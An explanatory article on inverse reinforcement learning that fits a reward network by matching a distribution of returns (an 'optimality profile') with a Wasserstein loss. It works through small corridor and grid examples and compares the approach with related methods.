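# Fitting a reward function by matching a distribution of returns

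## Rewards, returns and demonstrations of uneven quality

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by attempting it and receiving numerical scores, called rewards. Normally a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rule from recorded attempts at the task. Most methods assume that whoever made the recordings was good at the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020) proposed a method that drops this assumption. The recordings can range from terrible to excellent, as long as someone supplies a distribution describing how their quality varies.

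### States, rewards and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. An action is something the learner can do in a state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states from start to finish. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

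The reward function assigns a number to each state. Many papers define it on state-action pairs or on transitions between states, but Haug and colleagues use states alone for simplicity. The return of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … is the sum of its discounted rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

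A small example is a corridor of five cells with a pit at the left end and an exit at the right end. A walker starts in the middle, and the attempt ends at the pit or the exit. Each of the three inner cells has a reward of −1, the exit has +10, the pit has −20, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the exit passes through two inner cells first, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Walking straight into the pit gives −1 − 0.9 − 16.2 = −18.1. A walker who paces up and down forever gets −1 at every step, for a return of −10. With γ = 0, only the first state would count, and all three walks would have a return of −1.

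### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the task is to find a policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the inverse problem as starting from a log of decisions with the rewards missing. A labour economist has this problem when trying to infer what workers value from their choices between job offers. So does an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots and wants a reward function that would reproduce their flying.

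Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their argument for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's actions directly, which is that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. A reward function can also cover situations that the expert never met. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives the example of driving. Most people can drive, but few could write down exactly how speed should trade off against everything else a driver cares about.

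### Why even perfect demonstrations leave the reward open

The classic version of the task is to find a reward function under which the demonstrated policy is optimal, but far too many reward functions meet that condition.

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor always walks right. If the pit's reward changes from −20 to +5, walking into the pit has a return of 2.15, which is still less than the 6.2 from heading for the exit. Heading for the exit is better even from the cell next to the pit (4.58 against 3.5). The demonstrations are therefore consistent with either reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal, including walking right.

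Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application.

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one example. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger class of safe changes. These assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In a trajectory's discounted return, the added terms cancel in pairs, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.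 If final states have potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every trajectory starting at s₀, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change can produce bad policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

Changing the pit's reward from −20 to +5 is unsafe. It makes no difference to a policy trained in the original corridor, but if the pit is moved next to the start and the exit is put ten steps away, a walker trained on the +5 version heads straight for the pit. The change also affects how walkers are graded. Pacing forever (−10) is better than falling in (−18.1) when the pit's reward is −20, but worse when it is +5. A demonstrator who never goes near the pit provides no evidence for either value.

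Choosing among the candidates therefore requires something beyond the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals, and Abbeel and Ng allowed only weighted sums of known features. One can also assume a more detailed model of how experts behave, for instance that they choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine three standard models of this sort, and a whole set of rewards still fits under each. Recovering the exact reward requires outside knowledge about the reward itself. One sufficient condition, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to van der Laan and colleagues, is to know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

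### When the demonstrators are not experts

So far the demonstrator has been optimal, which is the easy case. Real recordings are usually worse. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that robot demonstrations often come from operators of differing proficiency, and that the feedback used to train language models comes from human raters who are imperfect in different ways. Recordings from learners and middling performers are also easier to get, because these people are common and produce recordings simply by practising, whereas excellent performers are few and their time is expensive.

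A method designed for near-optimal behaviour can learn a badly wrong reward function from such recordings. If seventy out of a hundred novices fall into the pit, the method will presumably give high reward to falling in. Kim and colleagues explain that fitting by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical approach, tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it is good.

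The method needs information about how good the demonstrations are. Kim and colleagues require an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible, and keep the reward functions that satisfy every bound. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, but it still contains useless reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward everywhere. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a paper on robot imitation, lists other signals researchers have tried, including confidence scores for demonstrations, rankings, and preferences between pairs. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) learn from both preferences and ranked demonstrations, including examples of what not to do, and find that combining types of feedback often helps.

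For some purposes, mixed demonstrations are better than uniformly excellent ones. Haug and colleagues use the example of surgery, where the success of an operation is too crude a measure of the surgeon's performance. A proper assessment looks at psychomotor skill, which shows in subtle features of the surgeon's movements that nobody can write down as a formula. A reward function that captured this skill could train a surgical robot or score trainees, and Haug and colleagues suggest that educational assessment might be the main reason for wanting one. Recordings of master surgeons alone would be a poor basis for scoring trainees, because they include little of the clumsy and middling work that the function would mostly have to score.

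This means the senior surgeon no longer has to perform the operations and instead judges recordings of other people performing them.

### The proposal

The method learns a reward function, represented by a neural network, mainly from a set of demonstrations and a distribution of returns. Haug and colleagues call this distribution an optimality profile. It gives an expert's opinion of what share of the demonstrations, counted from every step onward, falls at each level of return. Training adjusts the network until the returns it assigns to the demonstrations roughly match the profile, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Different reward functions can fit the same profile, so the expert also labels a few examples individually. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains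 a policy to maximise the learned reward.

With this method, the expert does not have to score thousands of separate moments. Haug and colleagues believe that experts would find a distribution of returns much easier to provide. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. The distributions in their experiments came from a simulator's own reward function, and they left eliciting them from human experts to future work.

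### Matching returns is different from matching states

In this field, the Wasserstein distance is better known from imitation methods that use it to compare state-action visits instead of returns. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adjust the learner's policy until its occupancy measure is close to the expert's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain their version with piles of dirt and holes. The expert's state-action pairs are the holes, and the learner's are the piles. At each step, the learner's reward is higher the less far its newest pile has to travel to holes that still have room. A single demonstration was enough for this method to make a simulated humanoid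 run.

These methods need good demonstrations, because a learner that brings the distance to zero visits the same states and takes the same actions as the demonstrator, in the same proportions, including the mistakes. A learner trained on the hundred novices from the corridor will fall into the pit about seventy times in a hundred.

The method of Haug and colleagues compares two distributions of returns for the same fixed set of demonstrations, and the learner's policy does not affect the comparison. One distribution consists of the returns that the candidate reward function gives the demonstrations, and the other is the profile that the expert supplied. A demonstration that ends in the pit is useful here because the profile includes some very low returns, which the network has to assign to some of the demonstrations.

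In practice, comparing states also requires choosing how to measure the distance between them, which for a robot means weighing joint angles against velocities. Dadashi and colleagues rescale each dimension by how much it varies in the expert's data, and for a door-opening task with camera images they have to learn the distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, identifies a badly chosen distance as one of the main reasons they fail. Returns are single numbers, so the distance between two returns can simply be their difference, which for 6.2 and −18.1, for example, is 24.3. But a single number captures very little about a trajectory, and quite different trajectories can have the same return.

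Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the distance is mostly used to compare what policies do. Zhu and colleagues describe using it to keep each policy update small, where shifting probability between two similar actions counts as a smaller change than shifting it between two very different ones. They also describe a way to add rewards to recordings that lack them, by matching the states in each recording to those in an expert's demonstration and giving a lower reward where the match is poor. This method can handle recordings of mixed quality, but it still needs a good demonstration as the reference.

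The closest approach in the survey is distributional reinforcement learning, which also compares distributions of returns. Its programs predict the whole distribution of returns that might follow an action, while ordinary ones predict only the average. Because each return is a single number, the Wasserstein distance between a prediction and its target is easy to compute by comparing quantiles. In distributional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards and the program learns the distribution of returns, whereas Haug and colleagues start with the distribution and solve for the rewards.

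## The target: a distribution of returns

An optimality profile is a histogram of returns. The method is meant for tasks where an expert has to estimate this histogram, but the definition is easier to follow in an example where we know the true rewards and can compute the profile exactly.

### From demonstrations to a histogram

Suppose there are two demonstrations. One visits the states A, B and C, which have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The other visits D and E, which have true rewards of 0 and 2. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

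Building the profile begins with listing each demonstration's suffixes. A suffix is the part of a trajectory from any step, including the first, to the end, so every visited state begins exactly one. The ABC demonstration has three suffixes (ABC, BC and C), and the DE demonstration has two (DE and E).

The next step is to compute the return of each suffix. Working backwards is quickest, because the return from any step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the return of a suffix the reward-to-go.

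| Suffix | Reward of its first state | Return with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 4 |
| BC | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| ABC | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 |
| DE | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Finally, we collect the returns and give every suffix the same weight, so the profile puts weight 1/5 on each of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

Real demonstrations have thousands of suffixes, most with slightly different returns, so the profile groups the returns into bins. Haug and colleagues usually used 20 to 50 bins. Wide bins lose detail. In the example, a bin from 1 up to 2 would merge the returns of 1 and 1.5.

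Researchers usually define a return distribution more narrowly, with one value for each complete attempt, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. Under that definition, the example has only two values, 1.5 and 1, and the return of 4 from state C doesn't appear. Because the profile includes every suffix, it reflects how much time the demonstrators spent in states that led to high reward, including states in the middle of an attempt.

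The profile describes a particular set of demonstrations, not the task in general. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) plots similar histograms for 10,000 random segments of behaviour, each at most 50 steps long, from policies saved at different points in training. Their shape depends on how the researchers collected the segments. If they had taken more segments from late in training, the histograms would presumably have shown more high returns, even though the task was the same. So anyone who adds or removes demonstrations may need a new profile.

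### The push-forward

Mathematicians call this construction a push-forward. It takes a collection of weighted items and a function that turns each item into a number, then assigns each number the total weight of the items that produce it. In the example, the items are the five suffixes, each with weight one fifth, and the function computes the return.

In symbols, if P is a distribution and f is a function, the push-forward f∗P gives a set of values S the probability

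(f∗P)(S) = P(f⁻¹(S)),

where f⁻¹(S) is the set of all items that f sends into S. For example, to find how much of the profile lies between 2 and 4, look for the suffixes with returns in that range. These are E, BC and C, so the answer is three fifths. If ρ is the distribution over suffixes and G is the function that computes a suffix's return, the profile is G∗ρ.

Approximating a push-forward doesn't require listing every suffix. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that drawing an item at random from P and applying f gives a random draw from f∗P. A few hundred randomly chosen suffixes can therefore approximate the whole histogram reasonably well.

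A candidate reward function also has a push-forward, called its induced return distribution, which we get by computing the candidate's returns for the same suffixes and keeping the same weights. Suppose a candidate gives all five states a reward of 1. Then C and E have a return of 1, BC and DE have a return of 1.5, and ABC has a return of 1.75. The induced distribution has two fifths of its weight on 1, two fifths on 1.5 and one fifth on 1.75. This doesn't match the profile, so the candidate is wrong.

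### Why returns and not single rewards

Haug and colleagues begin with a simpler idea, which they call slightly naive. Good policies tend to spend a lot of time in high-reward states and bad policies in low-reward states, so a histogram of single-step rewards should show how good the demonstrations are.

This histogram is the profile for γ = 0, because the return of a suffix is then the reward of its first state. Each visited state begins one suffix, so the distribution of returns over suffixes equals the distribution of rewards over visited states. In the five-state example, two fifths of the weight is on 0 (from A and D) and one fifth is on each of 1, 2 and 4.

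The simpler idea works badly when reward is rare. Haug and colleagues show this with a grid world that has one goal state with a reward of +10 and one failure state with a reward of −10. Reaching either state ends the attempt, and every other state has a reward of about 0. An excellent policy takes the shortest route to the goal, and a terrible one takes the shortest route to the failure state. In a large grid, both policies spend nearly all their time in the other states, so their reward histograms look almost identical.

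To put numbers on this, suppose that each route visits 20 states, including the last, and that the ordinary states have a reward of exactly 0. With γ = 0, both profiles have 95% of their weight on 0. They differ only in whether the other 5% is at +10 or −10, so an expert whose proportions were off by five percentage points could miss the difference between the best policy and the worst. With a higher γ, the final reward also affects the returns of earlier suffixes:

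| γ | Returns on the route to the goal | Average return, goal route | Average return, failure route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 for 19 suffixes, 10 for one | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 to 10 | 4.4 | −4.4 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 to 10 | 9.1 | −9.1 |
| 1 | 10 for all suffixes | 10 | −10 |

Rewards are this rare in some important applications. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) train language models to solve mathematics problems. The reward is 0 for every token (a word or piece of a word) until the model ends its answer. A checking program then gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers a thousand tokens long, a histogram of single rewards would have at least 99.9% of its weight on 0 however good the model was. With γ = 1, every suffix of an answer has a return of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

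A drawback of setting γ to 1 is that a slow success gets the same return as a fast one. Even a γ slightly below 1 gives the fast one a higher return. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

Haug and colleagues also interpret γ as a description of the expert. A value near 0 describes an expert who considers only the immediate reward, and a value near 1 describes one who credits a state for rewards far in the future. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1% of its value, while with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. In their experiments, which tested γ up to 0.9, higher values tended to produce better reward functions.

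### Long attempts count for more

Because every suffix has the same weight, long demonstrations have more influence than short ones. In the five-state example, the ABC demonstration accounts for three fifths of the profile and the DE demonstration for two fifths. If each demonstration counted equally, the returns of 1.5, 3 and 4 would each have a weight of one sixth, and the returns of 1 and 2 would each have a weight of one quarter.

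Haug and colleagues explain their choice with another small grid world, where every attempt starts in the lower left corner. With probability 0.8 the policy moves up and the attempt ends immediately, for a path of two states. With probability 0.2 it moves right and continues to a different end state, for a path of eight states. Ten typical attempts include eight short paths and two long ones, and each group has 16 suffixes in total. The short path and the long path therefore each get a weight of 0.5, even though the policy takes the short one four times as often.

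The general formula gives step t of trajectory s the probability

ρ(s, t) = P(s) / Σ ℓ(s′)P(s′),

where P(s) is the probability of the trajectory, ℓ is the number of states in a trajectory, and the sum runs over all trajectories s′. The denominator is the average length, here 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. Each of the two steps on the short path has a probability of 0.8/3.2 = 0.25, and each of the eight steps on the long path has a probability of 0.2/3.2 = 0.0625. Both paths add up to 0.5.

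The reasoning is that the policy spends as much time on the long path as on the short one. Haug and colleagues believe people judging behaviour would often find it natural to take length into account, though they note that the method also works with other weightings. People may not weight every step equally, however. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns of the peak-end rule, a tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moments and its end. Someone watching a long, dull attempt with a dramatic finish may give the finish much more than its share of the weight.

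A few very long attempts can also dominate the profile. In the corridor with the pit and the exit, walking straight to either end passes through three states, so one walker who paces up and down for 300 steps produces as many suffixes as a hundred who walk straight.

An attempt like this may never end, so Haug and colleagues cut trajectories off after a fixed number of steps. This distorts the returns near the cut. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, the pacing walker's early suffixes have returns close to −10, but the last suffix contains only one state and has a return of −1. That return is higher only because the trajectory was cut off.

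### What the profile leaves out

The profile records how many suffixes have each return, but not which ones. In the five-state example, it shows that one fifth of the suffixes have a return of 4, but not that this suffix starts at C. It also doesn't show that 1.5, 3 and 4 come from the same demonstration, in that order.

Histogram equalization, a similar technique in photo editing, changes the greys in a picture until their distribution matches a chosen target. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* points out that this matches the brightness values and not the positions of the pixels. A portrait and a landscape can have the same histogram, so the histogram alone doesn't show where the dark areas are.

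The omission also makes the profile short. One set of demonstrations that Haug and colleagues used had 20,000 time steps, but a histogram with 50 bins takes only 50 numbers.

### What a judge has to supply

When no simulator can compute the returns, a human judge has to choose a scale, a discount factor and the proportions.

The scale determines which numbers stand for terrible, middling and excellent. Its unit is arbitrary, but the judge has to use the same unit throughout, including for any individually scored trajectories.

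The scale also depends on the discount factor. A steady reward of 1 per step totals at most 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so the judge has to choose γ before putting numbers on returns. A surgeon assessing recordings of operations, for example, has to decide how much a clumsy movement should lower the returns from much earlier moments.

The proportions are probably the easiest part to get wrong, because they refer to suffixes, not attempts. Suppose a language model answers 60% of problems correctly, using 200 tokens for each correct answer and 600 for each wrong one. The correct answers then contain a third of all the tokens, so with γ = 1, only a third of the suffixes have a return of 1. A judge who wrote down 60% would be giving the success rate instead of the proportion of suffixes. Small errors did limited harm in Haug and colleagues' experiments, but this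 one would move more than a quarter of the weight from one end of the scale to the other.

A judge could avoid the mistake by picking steps at random from all the recordings, scoring the suffix that follows each one, and making a histogram of the scores. But the judge would then already have a return for each suffix, and the histogram would discard the information about which return belongs to which suffix.

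## The Wasserstein loss and how a network is trained on it

The returns that a candidate reward function assigns to the demonstrations form one histogram, and the expert's profile is another. Training requires a measure of how far apart the two histograms are and the direction to push each return to reduce it. Haug and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance as the measure and get the directions from a transport plan, a table produced by the same calculation.

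### Transport plans

In the earlier five-state example, the demonstrations are ABC and DE and the discount factor is 0.5. If a candidate gives a reward of 2 at C and E and 0 elsewhere, then C and E have a return of 2, BC and DE have a return of 1, and ABC has a return of 0.5. The profile has a fifth of its weight on each of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

To turn the candidate's histogram into the profile, some of the weight has to move. A transport plan lists how much goes from each return to each other return:

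| From / to | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Total | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the candidate's weight at that return, and each column adds up to the profile's weight. Many other tables have the same totals. For example, we could split every row evenly over the five columns. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest table:

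W_p(P, Q) = ( min over G of Σ |x − y|^p G(x, y) )^(1/p),

where G(x, y) is the weight that moves from x to y. With p = 1, this is the average distance that the weight moves. A higher p makes long moves count for more, and the root at the end puts the answer back into units of return. Haug and colleagues typically used p = 2.

### In one dimension, sorting is enough

The time needed to find the optimal transport plan between two sets of n points usually grows roughly as n³ log n, according to *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (Fatras, Zine and colleagues, 2021). But returns are single numbers, so the optimal plan can be found by sorting both lists and pairing them by rank, which takes only about n log n steps.

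| Rank | Candidate | Profile | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1.3 |

So W₁ is 1, and W₂ is the square root of 1.3, or about 1.14. The longest move, from 2 to 4, accounts for 40% of the total with p = 1 and 62% with p = 2. With p = 1, splitting every row evenly would have given a total of 1.24 instead of 1.

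Sorting works because uncrossing two crossed moves never increases the sum of the distances moved, each raised to the power p. Suppose a plan sends 1 to 4 and 2 to 1.5, which are moves of 3 and 0.5. Swapping the destinations gives moves of 0.5 and 2, which have a smaller sum. Swapping until no moves cross gives the sorted pairing. With p = 1 a crossed plan can tie with the sorted one, but with p = 2 its sum is always larger.

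If the lists have different lengths, we pair them by quantile, so the median goes with the median and the top tenth goes with the top tenth. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, write this as

W_p(P, Q) = ( ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)|^p du )^(1/p),

where F⁻¹(u) is the value that has a share u of the distribution at or below it.

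### Problems with other distances

The most common way to compare distributions in machine learning is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q). It compares the two weights in each bin and ignores how far apart the bins are. If P has weight in a bin where Q has none, the divergence is infinite. The candidate above has a fifth of its weight on 0.5, where the profile has none, so its divergence from the profile is infinite, and it would still be infinite if that return were 0.99 or minus a thousand. The divergence therefore couldn't be used to tell whether training was helping. This problem can arise at the start of training, because an untrained network's returns may not overlap with the profile at all.

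In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compare AI judges' scores on a five-point scale with people's scores. They prefer the Wasserstein distance because the Kullback-Leibler divergence treats the five scores as unordered categories, so it penalizes mistaking a 4 for a 5 as much as mistaking a 1 for a 5.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two weights at each value, is never infinite but has a similar weakness. It would normally be 1, its maximum, whether every return were 0.01 too high or 1,000 too high. W₁ would be 0.01 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

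### Matching a policy's returns to an expert's

Lazzati and Metelli show how much this choice can matter. They work on the reverse of the problem here, mostly assuming that the reward function is known and looking for a policy. They match the whole return distribution because they want the policy to reproduce an expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average return.

They prove that if the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst share α of attempts differ by at most ε/α. With ε = 1, for example, the averages over the worst 5% could differ by as much as 20. They also show that matching the distributions in total variation takes exponentially many demonstrations for some tasks. Even with (S − 1)^(H − 1) − 1 demonstrations, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps,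 no algorithm can bring the expected total variation below about 0.18 on these tasks. For 11 states and 10 steps, that is just under a billion demonstrations.

A policy that looks only at the current state can't always match an expert's return distribution. Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step task in which every such policy's return distribution is at least 0.5 away from the expert's. They therefore let the policy also depend on the reward collected so far, with each reward rounded to a multiple of some small number θ. Over H steps, the rounding adds at most Hθ to the distance, or 0.1 for ten steps and θ = 0.01. One of their algorithms counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state and running total, and copies those frequencies. Another needs far fewer demonstrations because it also uses knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

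The bound on averages holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to profile matching. In the five-state example, the candidate's average return is 1.3 and the profile's is 2.3, a gap of 1.0, which equals W₁. The bound doesn't cover individual suffixes, whose returns can be wrong by much more.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) object to using the Wasserstein distance for inverse reinforcement learning at all. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they point out that it measures how different two return distributions are without requiring the expert's to be the better one. They use first-order stochastic dominance instead. The expert's returns dominate the learner's if, for every threshold, the expert is at least as likely to exceed it. Their loss adds up the violations:

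∫₀¹ max(0, F⁻¹_learner(v) − F⁻¹_expert(v)) dv.

This loss is a one-sided version of W₁ that counts only the ranks where the learner's return is higher than the expert's. If the learner's returns were 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the expert's were 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the loss would be 0. If the two sets of returns were swapped, the loss would be 1, and W₁ is 1 in both cases.

The method also learns a distribution of rewards for each state and action instead of a single number. In a simulated running task with rare random penalties, its policy scored 3,469, against 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a policy that copied the expert's actions. Wu and colleagues also compared versions of their method on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Matching only average returns instead of using the dominance loss lowered the score from 1 to 0.22.

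Dominance makes sense when the demonstrator is good. Most of the hundred novices in the corridor fall into the pit, so there is no reason to want a reward function that puts them ahead. The profile handles this case because it directly specifies how good the demonstrations are.

### The training loop

Haug and colleagues start with a network that has random weights and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a minibatch, which is a small random set of suffixes from the demonstrations.
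2. Run the network on every state in those suffixes and add up the discounted rewards, which gives a predicted return for each suffix.
3. Make a histogram of the predicted returns.
4. Compute a transport plan from this histogram to the profile.
5. For each suffix, find the row of the plan for its predicted return and draw a target from that row at random, in proportion to the weights.
6. Compute the loss, (Σ |predicted return − target|^p)^(1/p), add the losses for the expert's extra labels, and adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the total.

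In the five-state example, suffix E has a predicted return of 2, and its row of the plan has equal weights at 3 and 4. If the draw gives 3, the prediction is 1 too low, so the update raises the reward of E. If suffix BC has a predicted return of 1 and the target drawn for it is 2, the update raises the rewards of both B and C, but pushes C half as strongly because γ is 0.5.

The targets depend on the network, since a different set of predicted returns would have led to a different plan. Haug and colleagues ignore this when they compute the gradient and treat the targets as constants. Step 6 is then ordinary regression. For an exact plan this is harmless, because a small enough change to the predictions leaves their ranks alone, and the targets depend only on the ranks. (Ties are an exception.)

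The plan in step 4 is not quite the cheapest one. Haug and colleagues minimise

(Σ |x − y|^p G(x, y))^(1/p) − λH(G),

where H(G) = −Σ G log G is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan spreads each row over more columns. The constant λ controls how much spreading to allow. They add this term for numerical stability. It also permits a fast standard algorithm, which fills a table with numbers that are smaller where the move is longer and then rescales the rows and columns in turn until the totals are right. Zhu and colleagues warn that this algorithm becomes slow and numerically fragile if λ is too small. Sorting has neither problem, so for single numbers the entropy term isn't strictly necessary.

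Haug and colleagues found that slowly lowering both the learning rate and λ during training usually helped. The root in step 6 may be one reason to lower the learning rate. With p = 2, the root keeps the gradient with respect to the predicted returns at a length of exactly 1, however small the errors are, so the steps don't shrink by themselves as the fit improves.

### Why they don't use a critic

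There is another way to compute W₁, which avoids transport plans:

W₁(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q),

where f can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. In the five-state example, f(x) = x reaches the maximum, because the averages are 2.3 and 1.3. The Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 method for generating images, trains a second network called a critic to find f. Haug and colleagues tried a critic and report that it "worked much worse" for them, without giving figures or a reason.

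One likely reason is that the limit on the slope is hard to enforce in a neural network. Fatras and colleagues note that the usual techniques, such as keeping all the critic's weights within 0.01 of zero, only approximate the Wasserstein distance. Another is that a critic gives a poorer signal. If it has learned f(x) = x, it pushes all five predicted returns upwards equally hard, even though the sorted pairing moves one of them by 0.5 and another by 2. Critics are useful for images, which can't be sorted, but sorting returns gives the exact distance without training a second network.

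### The targets follow the network's own ranking

The sorted pairing has a drawback that Haug and colleagues don't spell out, although it follows from the steps above. An exact plan gives the suffix with the highest predicted return the highest target, whether or not the suffix deserves it. These are the targets for the candidate in the five-state example:

| Suffix | True return | Predicted return | Target |
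|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| BC | 3 | 1 | 1.5 or 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| ABC | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DE | 1 | 1 | 1.5 or 2 |

The predicted returns of E and DE equal their true returns, but the targets move both predictions away from those values. BC has a higher true return than E but a lower target.

Suppose the network learns the average of each suffix's possible targets. Its predicted returns become 3.5 for C and E, 1.75 for BC and DE, and 1 for ABC. W₁ falls from 1 to 0.3, but the average error of the individual returns, measured against the true ones, only falls from 1 to 0.9. Most of the improvement in W₁ comes from stretching the predicted returns to the right range.

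Subasic and colleagues found the same thing when correcting the scores of AI judges. Their method replaces each AI score with the human score at the same quantile, which is how an exact plan chooses targets. They tested it and 16 other correction methods on about 62,000 judgements. Most methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rank correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Their own method was bound to leave the ranking unchanged, because it never gives a lower corrected score to a judgement with a higher original score.

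With a reward network, the order of the returns can change by accident, because suffixes share states and raising the reward of C also raises the returns of BC and ABC. Random draws can also break ties. But many different reward functions can match a profile perfectly, and nothing in the distribution loss favours the right order over a wrong one, so the order has to come from the expert's extra labels.

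### Too much entropy pulls the returns together

The entropy term can cause a different problem. Suppose a batch contains two suffixes, with predicted returns of 1 and 2, and the profile has half its weight on 1 and half on 4. The exact plan gives the lower suffix a target of 1 and the higher suffix a target of 4. As λ grows, the plan increasingly mixes the two targets. These figures are for the standard form of the problem, in which the cost is the average squared distance:

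| λ | Chance of the exact plan's target | Average target, lower suffix | Average target, higher suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.14 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 57% | 2.28 | 2.72 |
| Very large | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With a very large λ, every suffix draws its target from the whole profile, whatever the network predicted. The network then minimizes squared error by predicting the profile's average return for every suffix. In the five-state example, that average is 2.3, and W₁ would be 0.96, only slightly below its starting value of 1.

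Because the algorithm recomputes the plan at every step, the mixing either fades or grows stronger over time. Suppose the network reaches its average targets each time. With λ = 1, the gap between the two predicted returns grows from 1 to 2.7 and then to almost 3, and the mixing nearly disappears. With λ = 10, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.45 to 0.20, and both predictions end up at 2.5. The dividing line in this example is λ = 4.5.

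That threshold depends on the scale of the returns. If every return were ten times larger, the threshold would be 450. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the constant to suit the typical size of the costs. *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* (2025) automates this by multiplying the constant by the standard deviation of the costs.

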